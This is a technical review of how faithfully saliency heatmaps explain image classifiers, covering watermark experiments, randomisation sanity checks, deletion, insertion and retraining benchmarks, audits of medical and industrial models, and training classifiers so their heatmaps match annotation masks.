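The figure of 2% to 3% makes the heatmaps look worse than they are, because it comes from an analysis that pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups outweighs every other effect. Among only the photographs with the watermark, the averages and standard errors imply a clearer separation. If we pick one integrated-gradients map at random from each kind of training, the confounded one has the higher ratio about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

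Whether a watermark is informative is also a separate question from whether a network uses it. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the confounded test images, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their scores. A heatmap that highlighted it may have been partly faithful. Networks trained on balanced images might likewise use the watermark's pixels to correct for its effect on the picture underneath. A more direct test would compare each heatmap with how much the watermark changed that network's score on the same photograph.

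A second experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but the light watermark now had low numbers instead of high ones. With Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, the watermark's ratio fell below that of the same pixels without the watermark, even in the confounded networks. Integrated gradients gave the same result for the confounded and balanced networks. This is probably because these methods assign little importance to pixels with values close to zero. Deconvolution and the other form of LRP still highlighted the watermark.

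Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made whole photographs lighter or darker. For every method except deconvolution, the importance of the lightness channel followed the lightness of the test photograph, whether or not lightness had indicated the class in training.

These results come from small convolutional networks and default settings, and the experiments didn't include Grad-CAM. The results also cast doubt on the best-known success of heatmaps, the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because a bright tag might have shown up on the heatmap even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also found evidence that it did by cutting the tag out and pasting it into other photographs.

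### Replacing what the network has learned with random numbers

An easier check needs no special images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the first layer, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap stays the same after all the weights have been replaced, it can't be showing what the network learned. In a related check, they trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of the original network.

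Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge filter. The result for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in their maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a person could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

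Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets a top score on this check, because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they score so well.

A faithful heatmap can also change little when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to a plain lake surface, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers also carry much of the signal past the randomised part. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful heatmap ought to look much the same. They recommend using the check only to see whether a heatmap changes at all, not to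 rank the methods that pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the failure to the images used in the test. If a photograph contains only one object, in the middle, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so the trained and random networks can have the same heatmap without any fault in the method. They built images from two smaller photographs, one from each of two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In their examples, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed on ordinary photographs, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

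Grad-CAM passes the randomisation check but can still highlight a part of the image that the network ignores, so passing is only weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the network uses.

### A benchmark across networks

These tests use altered networks or unusual images. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth instead measured the importance of each part of ordinary photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how far the class score fell. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and the sum of the heatmap's values in each patch, and averaged it over the photographs.

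The researchers first trained each network further on a mix of whole photographs and photographs with one random patch missing, to prepare it for hidden patches. This hardly changed accuracy on whole photographs. The table shows some of their results for 23 methods, using a ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise.

| Heatmap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baselines | 0.26 |
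| Grad-CAM | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, single-colour baseline | 0.20 |
| Random masking (RISE) | 0.13 |
| Plain gradients | 0.13 |
| Gradient × input | 0.07 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own heatmap | 0.31 |
| BagNet-33, its own heatmap | 0.80 |

The last two networks were designed to be explained. BagNet scores small patches separately and adds up the results, so its heatmap is close to a record of its computation. It is less accurate than the ResNet-50, at 68% compared with 77%. Among the networks tested, the more accurate ones generally had lower heatmap scores. Deeper and wider networks scored lower, and a vision transformer scored lower than the ResNet-50. Taking absolute values reduced the scores of the better methods, cutting the best from 0.26 to 0.13, which is a reason not to judge a method only by its absolute values.

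The low scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because hiding one patch at a time misses substitutes. The toy classifier's Shapley map for the lake photograph would score only 0.82, even though its values are exact. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores combinations of patches. Still, substitutes alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.26.

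### How much a good overlap is worth

Required features tend to be conspicuous. A bird's head has an eye, a beak and sharp edges, and photographers usually place it against a blurred background. A heatmap that highlights conspicuous things will match the mask of such a feature whether or not the classifier uses that feature.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with required features, but Clark and colleagues' watermark results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a researcher counts a heatmap as finding the watermark if the ratio is at least 1.5. If the ratios for integrated gradients follow a bell curve, about 95% of the maps from confounded networks would count, but so would about 82% of those from balanced networks, for which the watermark's presence did not help predict the class. If both kinds of network were equally likely beforehand, one such match would raise the probability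 that the network is confounded from 50% to only 54%. The edge filter would reach the same ratio in roughly 70% of the photographs.

These numbers apply to one watermark and one small network, and the estimate could be quite different for a bird's head. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that several attribution methods beat a random baseline in a careful test on photographs of objects, although random heatmaps are easy to beat and an edge filter would be a harder baseline. The methods lose their usual advantage in the paper's own task, detecting AI-generated images, where the evidence is a faint texture spread over the picture instead of a compact object.

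The value of a match also depends on the feature. Good overlap with a faint lesion in dense tissue is stronger evidence than good overlap with a bright lesion on a dark background, because a map that only followed contrast would miss the faint one. The choice of photographs matters too. When an image contains two equally conspicuous objects and only one is relevant to the label, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, a map that follows conspicuous things will highlight both. Collections such as ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, rarely allow this test. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, uses ImageNet photographs with object masks, but it scores localisation and faithfulness separately, so covering the object isn't enough for a good faithfulness score.

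Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heatmap method before using it to interpret a real classifier. The researcher first trains a network that is guaranteed to use a known, planted feature and checks that the method highlights it. For a comparison with required features, the planted feature should be about as large and conspicuous as the real one. Training a second network for which the same feature is useless is also useful. If the method highlights the feature equally in both networks, a heatmap that matches the required features is very weak evidence that the real classifier relies on them.

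## What does the split say about the heatmap's faithfulness?

An attribution method that finds a planted watermark may still miss the evidence the classifier used in a given photograph. A researcher can check by hiding the region the heatmap highlights and running the classifier again. The result's meaning depends on whether that region lies on the required features.

### Four outcomes

| Where the heatmap lies | Hiding the region changes the decision | Hiding the region changes nothing |
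|---|---|---|
| On required features | The classifier depends on them in this image, perhaps along with other things | Other evidence is enough for the decision, and the map is incomplete |
| Off the required features | The map has exposed a fault in the classifier | The map has failed, and its overlap score says nothing about the classifier |

The toy classifier can produce all four. Its score is 3 × max(H, B) + 2 × W, and it answers "bird" at 4 or more. The lake photograph scores 5. Suppose a heatmap highlights only the wing. Hiding the wing lowers the score to 3 and changes the answer, so the classifier does depend on the wing. But it also needs either the head or the water, and the heatmap highlights neither.

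Suppose the heatmap highlights only the head. Hiding the head leaves the toy classifier's score at 5, because the water makes up for it. A classifier that ignored heads would give the same score, so this test doesn't show whether the map is wrong or only incomplete. In the test for substitutes, hiding the head and the water together lowers the score by 3 points, although hiding either one alone doesn't change it. The classifier therefore does use the head, and the map is incomplete because it omits the water.

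A photograph of a loose wing floating on a pond also scores 5. A heatmap that highlights the water doesn't overlap with the required features, but hiding the water lowers the score to 2. The heatmap therefore correctly shows that the classifier relies on the water, which it shouldn't do.

Sometimes the annotation mask is at fault instead. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly by the missing strokes on its left. A heatmap that highlights this empty space marks pixels outside the digit, but their emptiness is a good reason to label the image a 3.

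A heatmap of the lake photograph that highlights the corner tag has failed, because hiding the tag never changes the score. Hiding the water alone doesn't change the score either, even though the classifier can use the water. Before rejecting a map, the researcher should therefore also hide the required features, which are the head and wing. With those hidden, the score is 3. It stays at 3 when the tag is also hidden, but falls to 0 when the water is hidden instead.

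Hiding a highlighted region can also make the classifier more confident, which means the region was evidence against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by removing the part of the input with the largest weight. In models that answer questions about photographs, this raised confidence in the original answer in 40% of cases when the weights were raw attention. Raw attention is never negative, so it can't mark evidence against an answer. Multiplying it by its gradient gives it a sign, and the figure then fell to 6%. Other removal scores mostly did not detect the problem, probably because they average over many parts of the input.

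### Why overlap can't separate the outcomes

An overlap score compares only the map and the mask, so very different classifiers can get the same score. If the head and wing are the same size, a map that highlights only the head has an IoU of 0.5 with a mask of both. The IoU is the same whether the map is for the toy classifier, a classifier that ignores heads (3 + 2 × W), or one that stops outputting "bird" when the head is hidden (1.5 × H + 1.5 × B + 2 × W).

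High overlap can also be uninformative. A heatmap that covers the whole handwritten 3 matches the digit's outline perfectly, but Samek and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8 or a 9.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Hiding one region gives a verdict at one threshold. Samek and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by removing parts of the image one after another, starting with the part the heatmap ranks highest, and recording the class score each time. This gives a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the parts in the same order. If L is the number of parts, the averages are

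deletion = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ f(image without its top k parts)

insertion = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ f(only the top k parts)

where k runs from 0 to L. A good heatmap should have a low deletion average, because the score collapses early, and a high insertion average, because the score recovers early. The next table compares three orders for the toy classifier's lake photograph.

| Order, most important first | Scores during deletion | Deletion average | Scores during insertion | Insertion average |
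|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing, head, water, tag | 5, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 0, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 |
| wing, head, tag, water | 5, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.8 | 0, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 |
| tag, water, head, wing | 5, 5, 5, 2, 0 | 3.4 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 5 | 2.2 |

The second row ranks the water last, as if it didn't matter. Deletion penalises this mistake because the water keeps the score at 3 until the end, but insertion doesn't, because the wing and head bring the score to 5 before the water appears.

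Swapping the head and the water in the first row doesn't change either average. The curves can't show whether the evidence lies on the required features, so they don't replace an overlap score.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

An image has no "absent" value for a pixel, so removing a region means replacing it with something else. Samek and colleagues used random values, reasoning that a region matters if changing it arbitrarily lowers the score. Others use black, grey, the average colour or a blurred copy.

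Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that this happens even for a linear classifier. For example, suppose the score is 3 × x₁ + x₂, where the pixels x₁ and x₂ have the values 0.2 and 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by 0.6 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ seems more important. Gradient × input ranks the pixels in the same order as setting them to zero, and the plain gradient ranks them in the same order as adding noise, although both methods describe the classifier correctly.

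The replacement itself can also disrupt the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested heatmaps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The table shows some of the paper's deletion averages. Attention masking blocks the removed patches inside the transformer, so the network never processes a replacement.

| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
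|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps barely differed from a random order. The "black" was far darker than anything in the test scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network's output wherever they were. With attention masking, all three heatmaps did clearly better than the random order. In the malignant example shown, the class-specific maps all highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed substantially across the test set. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

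HiResCAM's result is surprising because it was the only method that highlighted nothing in the dead zone of the modified VGG16. Apparently, a method can exclude regions the network can't use and still misrank the regions it does use.

The ideal replacement would remove all information and still leave an image like those in the training data. Picard and colleagues found that common replacements that do better on one of these criteria do worse on the other. Networks often gave a confident label even to an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so the replacement wasn't neutral. They instead designed an image for the particular network that makes the features just before its final layer all close to zero. This improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

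Insertion rankings were much more stable across replacements, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, since the curve starts with an image that has no content. Picard and colleagues think insertion mainly rewards heatmaps that quickly make the image look normal again. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* considers such measures too unreliable to produce trustworthy rankings of attribution methods.

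### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by training on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
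3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means that the heatmaps found more of the useful pixels.

A ResNet-50 was right 76.7% of the time on intact ImageNet photographs and 0.5% of the time after Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the first network rather than from a loss of information.

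When the classifier was retrained, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal and no better than an edge filter. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show what retraining corrects. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of them informative, and they tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative numbers, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they reached the informative numbers.

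But ROAR doesn't test the classifier that the heatmaps explain. If accuracy stays high after retraining, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the rest of the image may contain the same information. Suppose every bird in a dataset was photographed on a lake, and the classifier relies entirely on the head. If the heatmaps were accurate, ROAR would remove every head, and the new network would learn to use the water. ROAR would then give the heatmaps a poor score even though they were accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that information can be redundant and suggest removing different amounts of the image, since accuracy should fall sharply once no pixels with that information remain.

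*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that ROAR rests on a hidden assumption that a heatmap should identify every feature useful for the task. A heatmap is only supposed to identify the features the classifier uses, and a trained classifier need not use every useful feature.

Negative scores make the mismatch worse. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes strongly negative pixels last, even though they can be very informative. Suppose "bird" and "aeroplane" have equal scores, and a pair of outstretched wings adds 1 to "bird" and 2 to "aeroplane". The probability of "bird" falls from 50% to 27%, so a heatmap of that probability correctly gives the wings a negative value. ROAR leaves them in the image, and the new network can learn to recognise birds from them.

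Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, then testing whether the network can relearn the task from those pixels alone. The version that needs the least computation adjusts only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training images, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the test also remains closer to the original classifier.

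On three small image collections, every version of the keep test ranked integrated gradients above noise-averaged gradients, while ROAR's rankings varied from one collection to the next. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. The argument is somewhat circular, since the test is supposed to show whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated gradients also had an advantage because its heatmap and the test used the same baseline to define a missing pixel, the kind of match that Picard and colleagues warn about. The keep test can still contradict the theory, though. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well for a ResNet-50 but hardly better than random for a Swin transformer.

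Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and found that it barely distinguished the methods. A retrained network may also be able to infer the class from the positions of the kept pixels, as may have happened in Carter and colleagues' experiment with sparse pixels.

ROAR also seems to give blurry heatmaps better scores. In a test on very small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that a detailed heatmap scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but about the same once it was smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test. This is probably because a smooth map removes whole patches, while a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones.

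### Getting the score back by another route

Even with perfect replacement pixels, an insertion curve would show only that the inserted pixels can produce the score. The full image may have produced it differently. Suppose the water in the lake photograph is slightly faint, with B = 0.9. The rule takes the larger of H and B, so the 3 points in the original decision come from the head. Inserting the wing and the water gives 3 × 0.9 + 2 = 4.7, which is enough for "bird", even though the original decision didn't use the water.

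Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To see how far it can go, they built an attribution method that searches directly for the heatmap with the best insertion score. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, its insertion score averaged 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but its maps were scattered fragments.

They then tested whether the high score depended on the features behind the original decision. For each intact photograph, they switched off the most important channels (the network's internal feature detectors) in a late layer, one at a time, until the probability of the class had fallen by at least half. They kept those channels off, repeated the insertion test, and calculated

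ρ = (insertion average with the channels off) / (insertion average with the channels on)

A low ρ means the inserted pixels work through the same channels as the original photograph. For the ResNet-50, ρ was 0.433 for Grad-CAM and 0.822 for the optimised maps. Switching off the channels that had supported the original decision therefore lowered the optimised maps' insertion score from 0.849 to about 0.70. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left the insertion scores almost unchanged (ρ ≈ 0.995).

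Zhang and McMillan also started the search from a completely black image, so there was no photograph to explain. The search still produced the requested class for 97.1% of targets on the ResNet-50. To prevent this, they blocked any step that would push an internal value further from its value in the original photograph. The success rate on black images fell to 0.1%, and ρ to 0.422. The insertion average was still 0.590, slightly above Grad-CAM's.

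The unconstrained method was designed to exploit the insertion score, so its result doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps get their scores this way. Other methods with reasonable insertion scores had a ρ between 0.38 and 0.46 on the ResNet-50. The experiment does show that a very high insertion score isn't proof of faithfulness, particularly if a method optimises something close to that score. The ρ test also has limits. Its result depends on which layer and channels the researcher switches off, and a version for a vision transformer did not separate the optimised maps from those from two ordinary methods.

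### An audit of medical vision-language models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied overlap scores and a removal test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in writing. Each question was whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding, so the models were in effect yes-or-no classifiers. They mainly tested the medical model MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it.

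A test on 637 X-rays compared the brightest tenth of MedGemma's attention map with the radiologists' boxes and with boxes in the wrong place. The radiologists' boxes had a coverage score of 0.037. Shifting them raised the score to 0.042, and moving them to random distant positions raised it to 0.052. Without the misplaced boxes for comparison, a reader might have mistaken 0.037 for weak agreement.

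Sadanandan and Behzadan measured what the models used by making an occlusion map of each X-ray with grey patches on a 16 × 16 grid. The table shows the occlusion map's rank correlation with the attention map, and how much of each map fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Qwen3-VL is a general-purpose model and was tested on a coarser grid. LLaVA-RAD is another radiology model.

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | Attention inside the boxes | Occlusion effect inside the boxes |
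|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, fully fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The attention map's overlap with the marked regions understated how much MedGemma relied on them and overstated how much Qwen3-VL did. LLaVA-RAD was the only model with a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any visual evidence for its map to show.

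The negative correlations are small and may not generalise. On a second collection of X-rays, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Covering one patch at a time also understates a patch's importance when the model can get the same information from other patches. It is safer to conclude that these attention maps contain little information about which patches matter.

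To check the tests, Sadanandan and Behzadan computed overlap scores for Grad-CAM heatmaps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both classifiers' heatmaps clearly beat shuffled maps. The researchers conclude that the tests can detect a good heatmap, but the contrast with the vision-language models is weaker than this suggests. One of the classifiers, a DenseNet, had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the radiologists' detailed outlines, while the best vision-language map had 21.4%. The DenseNet's insertion average beat a random order by only 0.024, which equals the largest difference reported for any vision-language model.

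Another test, which doesn't use heatmaps, compared the effect of covering the radiologists' box with that of covering a random region of the same size. For CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, covering the box had a much larger effect on one collection, but the difference was close to zero on the other, so the model seems to rely on the required region for some sets of images and not for others.

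### An audit of industrial inspection models

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* examines whether some heatmaps are more faithful because the method suits the network. Its hypothesis is that heatmaps are more faithful when the method more directly uses the operations that lead to the decision. If so, attention rollout should be more faithful than Grad-CAM for a vision transformer.

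Results on maps of defective silicon wafers supported the hypothesis at first. When deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, a small vision transformer with rollout had a deletion average of 0.22. Three networks with Grad-CAM had averages between 0.44 and 0.54, and for two of them, a ResNet and a DenseNet, deleting pixels in random order did about as well. Grad-CAM on the vision transformer scored 0.49, so the advantage came from rollout, not the transformer.

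Random masking (RISE) then beat rollout. RISE uses no information from inside the network, yet its deletion averages were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks. This is partly to be expected, because RISE and the deletion test both black out pixels and record the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* therefore treats a good fit between method and network as a sign that they are compatible, not as a guarantee of the best heatmap.

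The order changed when blurring replaced the zeros. The vision transformer's average rose to 0.69, and the ResNet became the best of the four at 0.56. Zero means "no chip here" on a wafer map, so it removes a defect cleanly, whereas blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it to recognise. This is a good reason to use zeros on wafer maps, but it also limits the result to one kind of image and one kind of removal.

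The audit next used product photographs, some with defects that people had outlined. These photographs allow a direct comparison between overlap and removal, with two heatmaps for each network.

| Network | Heatmap | IoU with the defect | Deletion average (lower is better) | Insertion average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.413 | 0.846 |
| ResNet18 | RISE | 0.165 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
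| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.909 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.162 | 0.709 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.671 | 0.944 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.206 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.244 | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| ViT-Tiny | RISE | 0.116 | 0.656 | 0.792 |

In all four networks, the heatmap that matched the defect better had the worse deletion average. Anyone who chose by overlap would have picked the map whose highlighted pixels could be removed with less effect on the network's decision. But on insertion, the map with more overlap did better in three of the four networks. The averages alone don't show whether its highlighted pixels are enough to restore the decision without being needed for it, as with the wing and head in the toy example, or whether the replacement pixels affected the two tests differently.

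## If a classifier is trained to pass the check, does it use better reasons?

Developers can also train a classifier to improve any score for the match between its heatmap and an annotation mask. They add a penalty for heatmap values outside the mask, and training reduces this penalty along with the classification errors. The resulting classifier may rely more on the required features, or it may use the same evidence as before and only its heatmap may have changed. Experiments that remove or reverse a shortcut can distinguish these two outcomes. They suggest that the classifier's reasons sometimes improve, but often by less than its heatmap does.

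### A penalty outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the best-known form of the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, a title that Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber later reused for a different paper. Training minimises

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σₚ (Aₙₚ × gₙₚ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

gₙₚ = ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ) / ∂xₙₚ

The sum before λ₁ is the ordinary classification loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class for image n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k. The λ₁ term is the new penalty, where Aₙₚ is 1 if people have marked pixel p as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and gₙₚ is the gradient at that pixel. The λ₂ term discourages large weights θ.

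With λ₁ = 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, two irrelevant pixels with gradients of 0.01 and 0.03 add 1,000 × (0.0001 + 0.0009) = 1 to the loss. Pixels nobody marked as irrelevant add nothing. The researchers chose not to reward large gradients on relevant pixels, because these gradients should be small when the network is confident.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy was about 96%, the same as for this kind of network on ordinary digits. This is good evidence that the network's reasons changed, because a network that still relied on the squares would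 have made many mistakes.

According to Ross and colleagues, constraining the explanations should change the model's behaviour if the explanations faithfully describe that behaviour. A gradient describes the network's behaviour only close to the training image, so a network could in principle satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut. In the digit experiment, the square's possible shades were 25 levels apart. A network that rounded each shade to the nearest of these values would have a gradient of zero on the square in every training image, but could still identify the digit from the square's shade.

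*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) narrows this loophole by penalising gradients throughout a small region around each training image. This would catch the rounding rule if the region were wide enough to include a jump from one value to the next. Accuracy on the paper's benchmarks averaged 6% higher than with earlier methods, and the method needed annotations for only 20% of the training images.

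### Similar accuracy, opposite heatmaps

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned two versions of it. One was fine-tuned to make its Grad-CAM heatmap match the radiologists' masks, and the other to match the inverted masks, which cover everything except the marked region. The added loss was the average squared difference between the heatmap and its target, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

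The table shows results for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the area around the heart). The hit rates come from the pointing game, scored against the radiologists' masks.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Before fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Heatmap trained into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
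| Atelectasis | Heatmap trained out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Before fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heatmap trained into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heatmap trained out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The networks may have learned to use different parts of the X-ray, each containing enough evidence, or they may use much the same evidence and differ only in their heatmaps.

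The toy classifier, which answers "bird" at 4 points or more, shows how a heatmap can change while the answers stay the same. Suppose fine-tuning adds a detector that responds in the corner of every image and always adds 10 points to the score. If the threshold also rises from 4 to 14, no answer changes. But Grad-CAM multiplies each detector's response by its weight, so the brightest point of the map would now be in the corner. The heart is always in roughly the same place on chest X-rays, so a similar detector in the middle of the image could produce a high hit rate without making the network use the heart any more than before. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the AUC and the hit rate can't rule it out.

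Other heatmaps were harder to change. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with plain gradients, integrated gradients, noise-averaged gradients and LRP on three kinds of network. The share of the heatmap inside the mask differed by at most 17 percentage points between the two versions, and hardly at all for LRP. The two versions sometimes differed in accuracy too. In one case, the AUC was 0.76 for the version trained to put its heatmap inside the mask and 0.61 for the version trained to put it outside, which suggests that this training changed more than the heatmap.

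### Tests that separate the two readings

Suppose someone trains the toy classifier until its heatmap no longer highlights the water. The training may have changed the classifier's reasons, so that its rule is now, for example, 3 × H + 2 × W, or it may have changed only the heatmap and left the rule as 3 × max(H, B) + 2 × W.

| Photograph | Reasons changed | Only the heatmap changed |
|---|---|---|
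| Whole bird on a lake | 5, bird | 5, bird |
| Whole bird on a lawn | 5, bird | 5, bird |
| Loose wing on a pond | 2, not bird | 5, bird |

A tester can tell the two classifiers apart using the image of the wing on the pond, because it contains the shortcut but lacks a required feature. Images of whole birds can't be used for this, however many are in the test set. More generally, a tester can remove the shortcut, randomize it, or reverse it so that it points to the wrong class. The tester can also show the network only the required features or only the shortcut, and compare its accuracy.

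Computing the heatmap with a different attribution method is a weaker test, since related methods can be wrong in the same way, but it can still reveal a problem. For example, the neural harmonizer's gain in agreement with people disappeared when the heatmaps were computed with attention rollout. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports a similar problem in text classifiers. Training could "hack" the top layer's attention weights so that they matched the words people had marked, with little evidence that the classifier relied more on those words. Methods that trace information through the whole network were harder to manipulate this way, but training their attributions to match the marked words made the classifiers less accurate.

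### Cheap boxes and four ways to penalise

Outlining objects in thousands of photographs is expensive, so *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used bounding boxes and compared four penalties on two large collections of everyday photographs. In the table, h is the heatmap on a scale with a maximum of 1, M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and |M| is the number of pixels in the box.

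| Penalty | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −Σ M × h / Σ h | Raises the share of the heatmap inside the box |
| L1 | average of \|M − h\| | Fills the box evenly and clears the rest |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | −(1/\|M\|) Σ M × log h | Raises values inside the box, ignores the outside |
| RRR* | Σ (1 − M) × h² | Lowers values outside the box, ignores the inside |

RRR* extends Ross and colleagues' penalty to any differentiable heatmap. The energy penalty gave the best share inside the box, and L1 gave the best IoU. Both results are expected, because the energy penalty is the negative of that share and L1 pushes the heatmap to fill the box. A high score on the measure used for training is therefore weak evidence of anything else.

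However, the energy penalty still worked when Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 50%, because it doesn't force the network to highlight the background in the corners of the box. It also needed few annotations. With boxes on 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, the share rose by up to 23 percentage points while the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points.

On ordinary test photographs, better heatmaps usually came with somewhat lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues point out that the background still helps classify these photographs, so a network that ignores it loses useful information.

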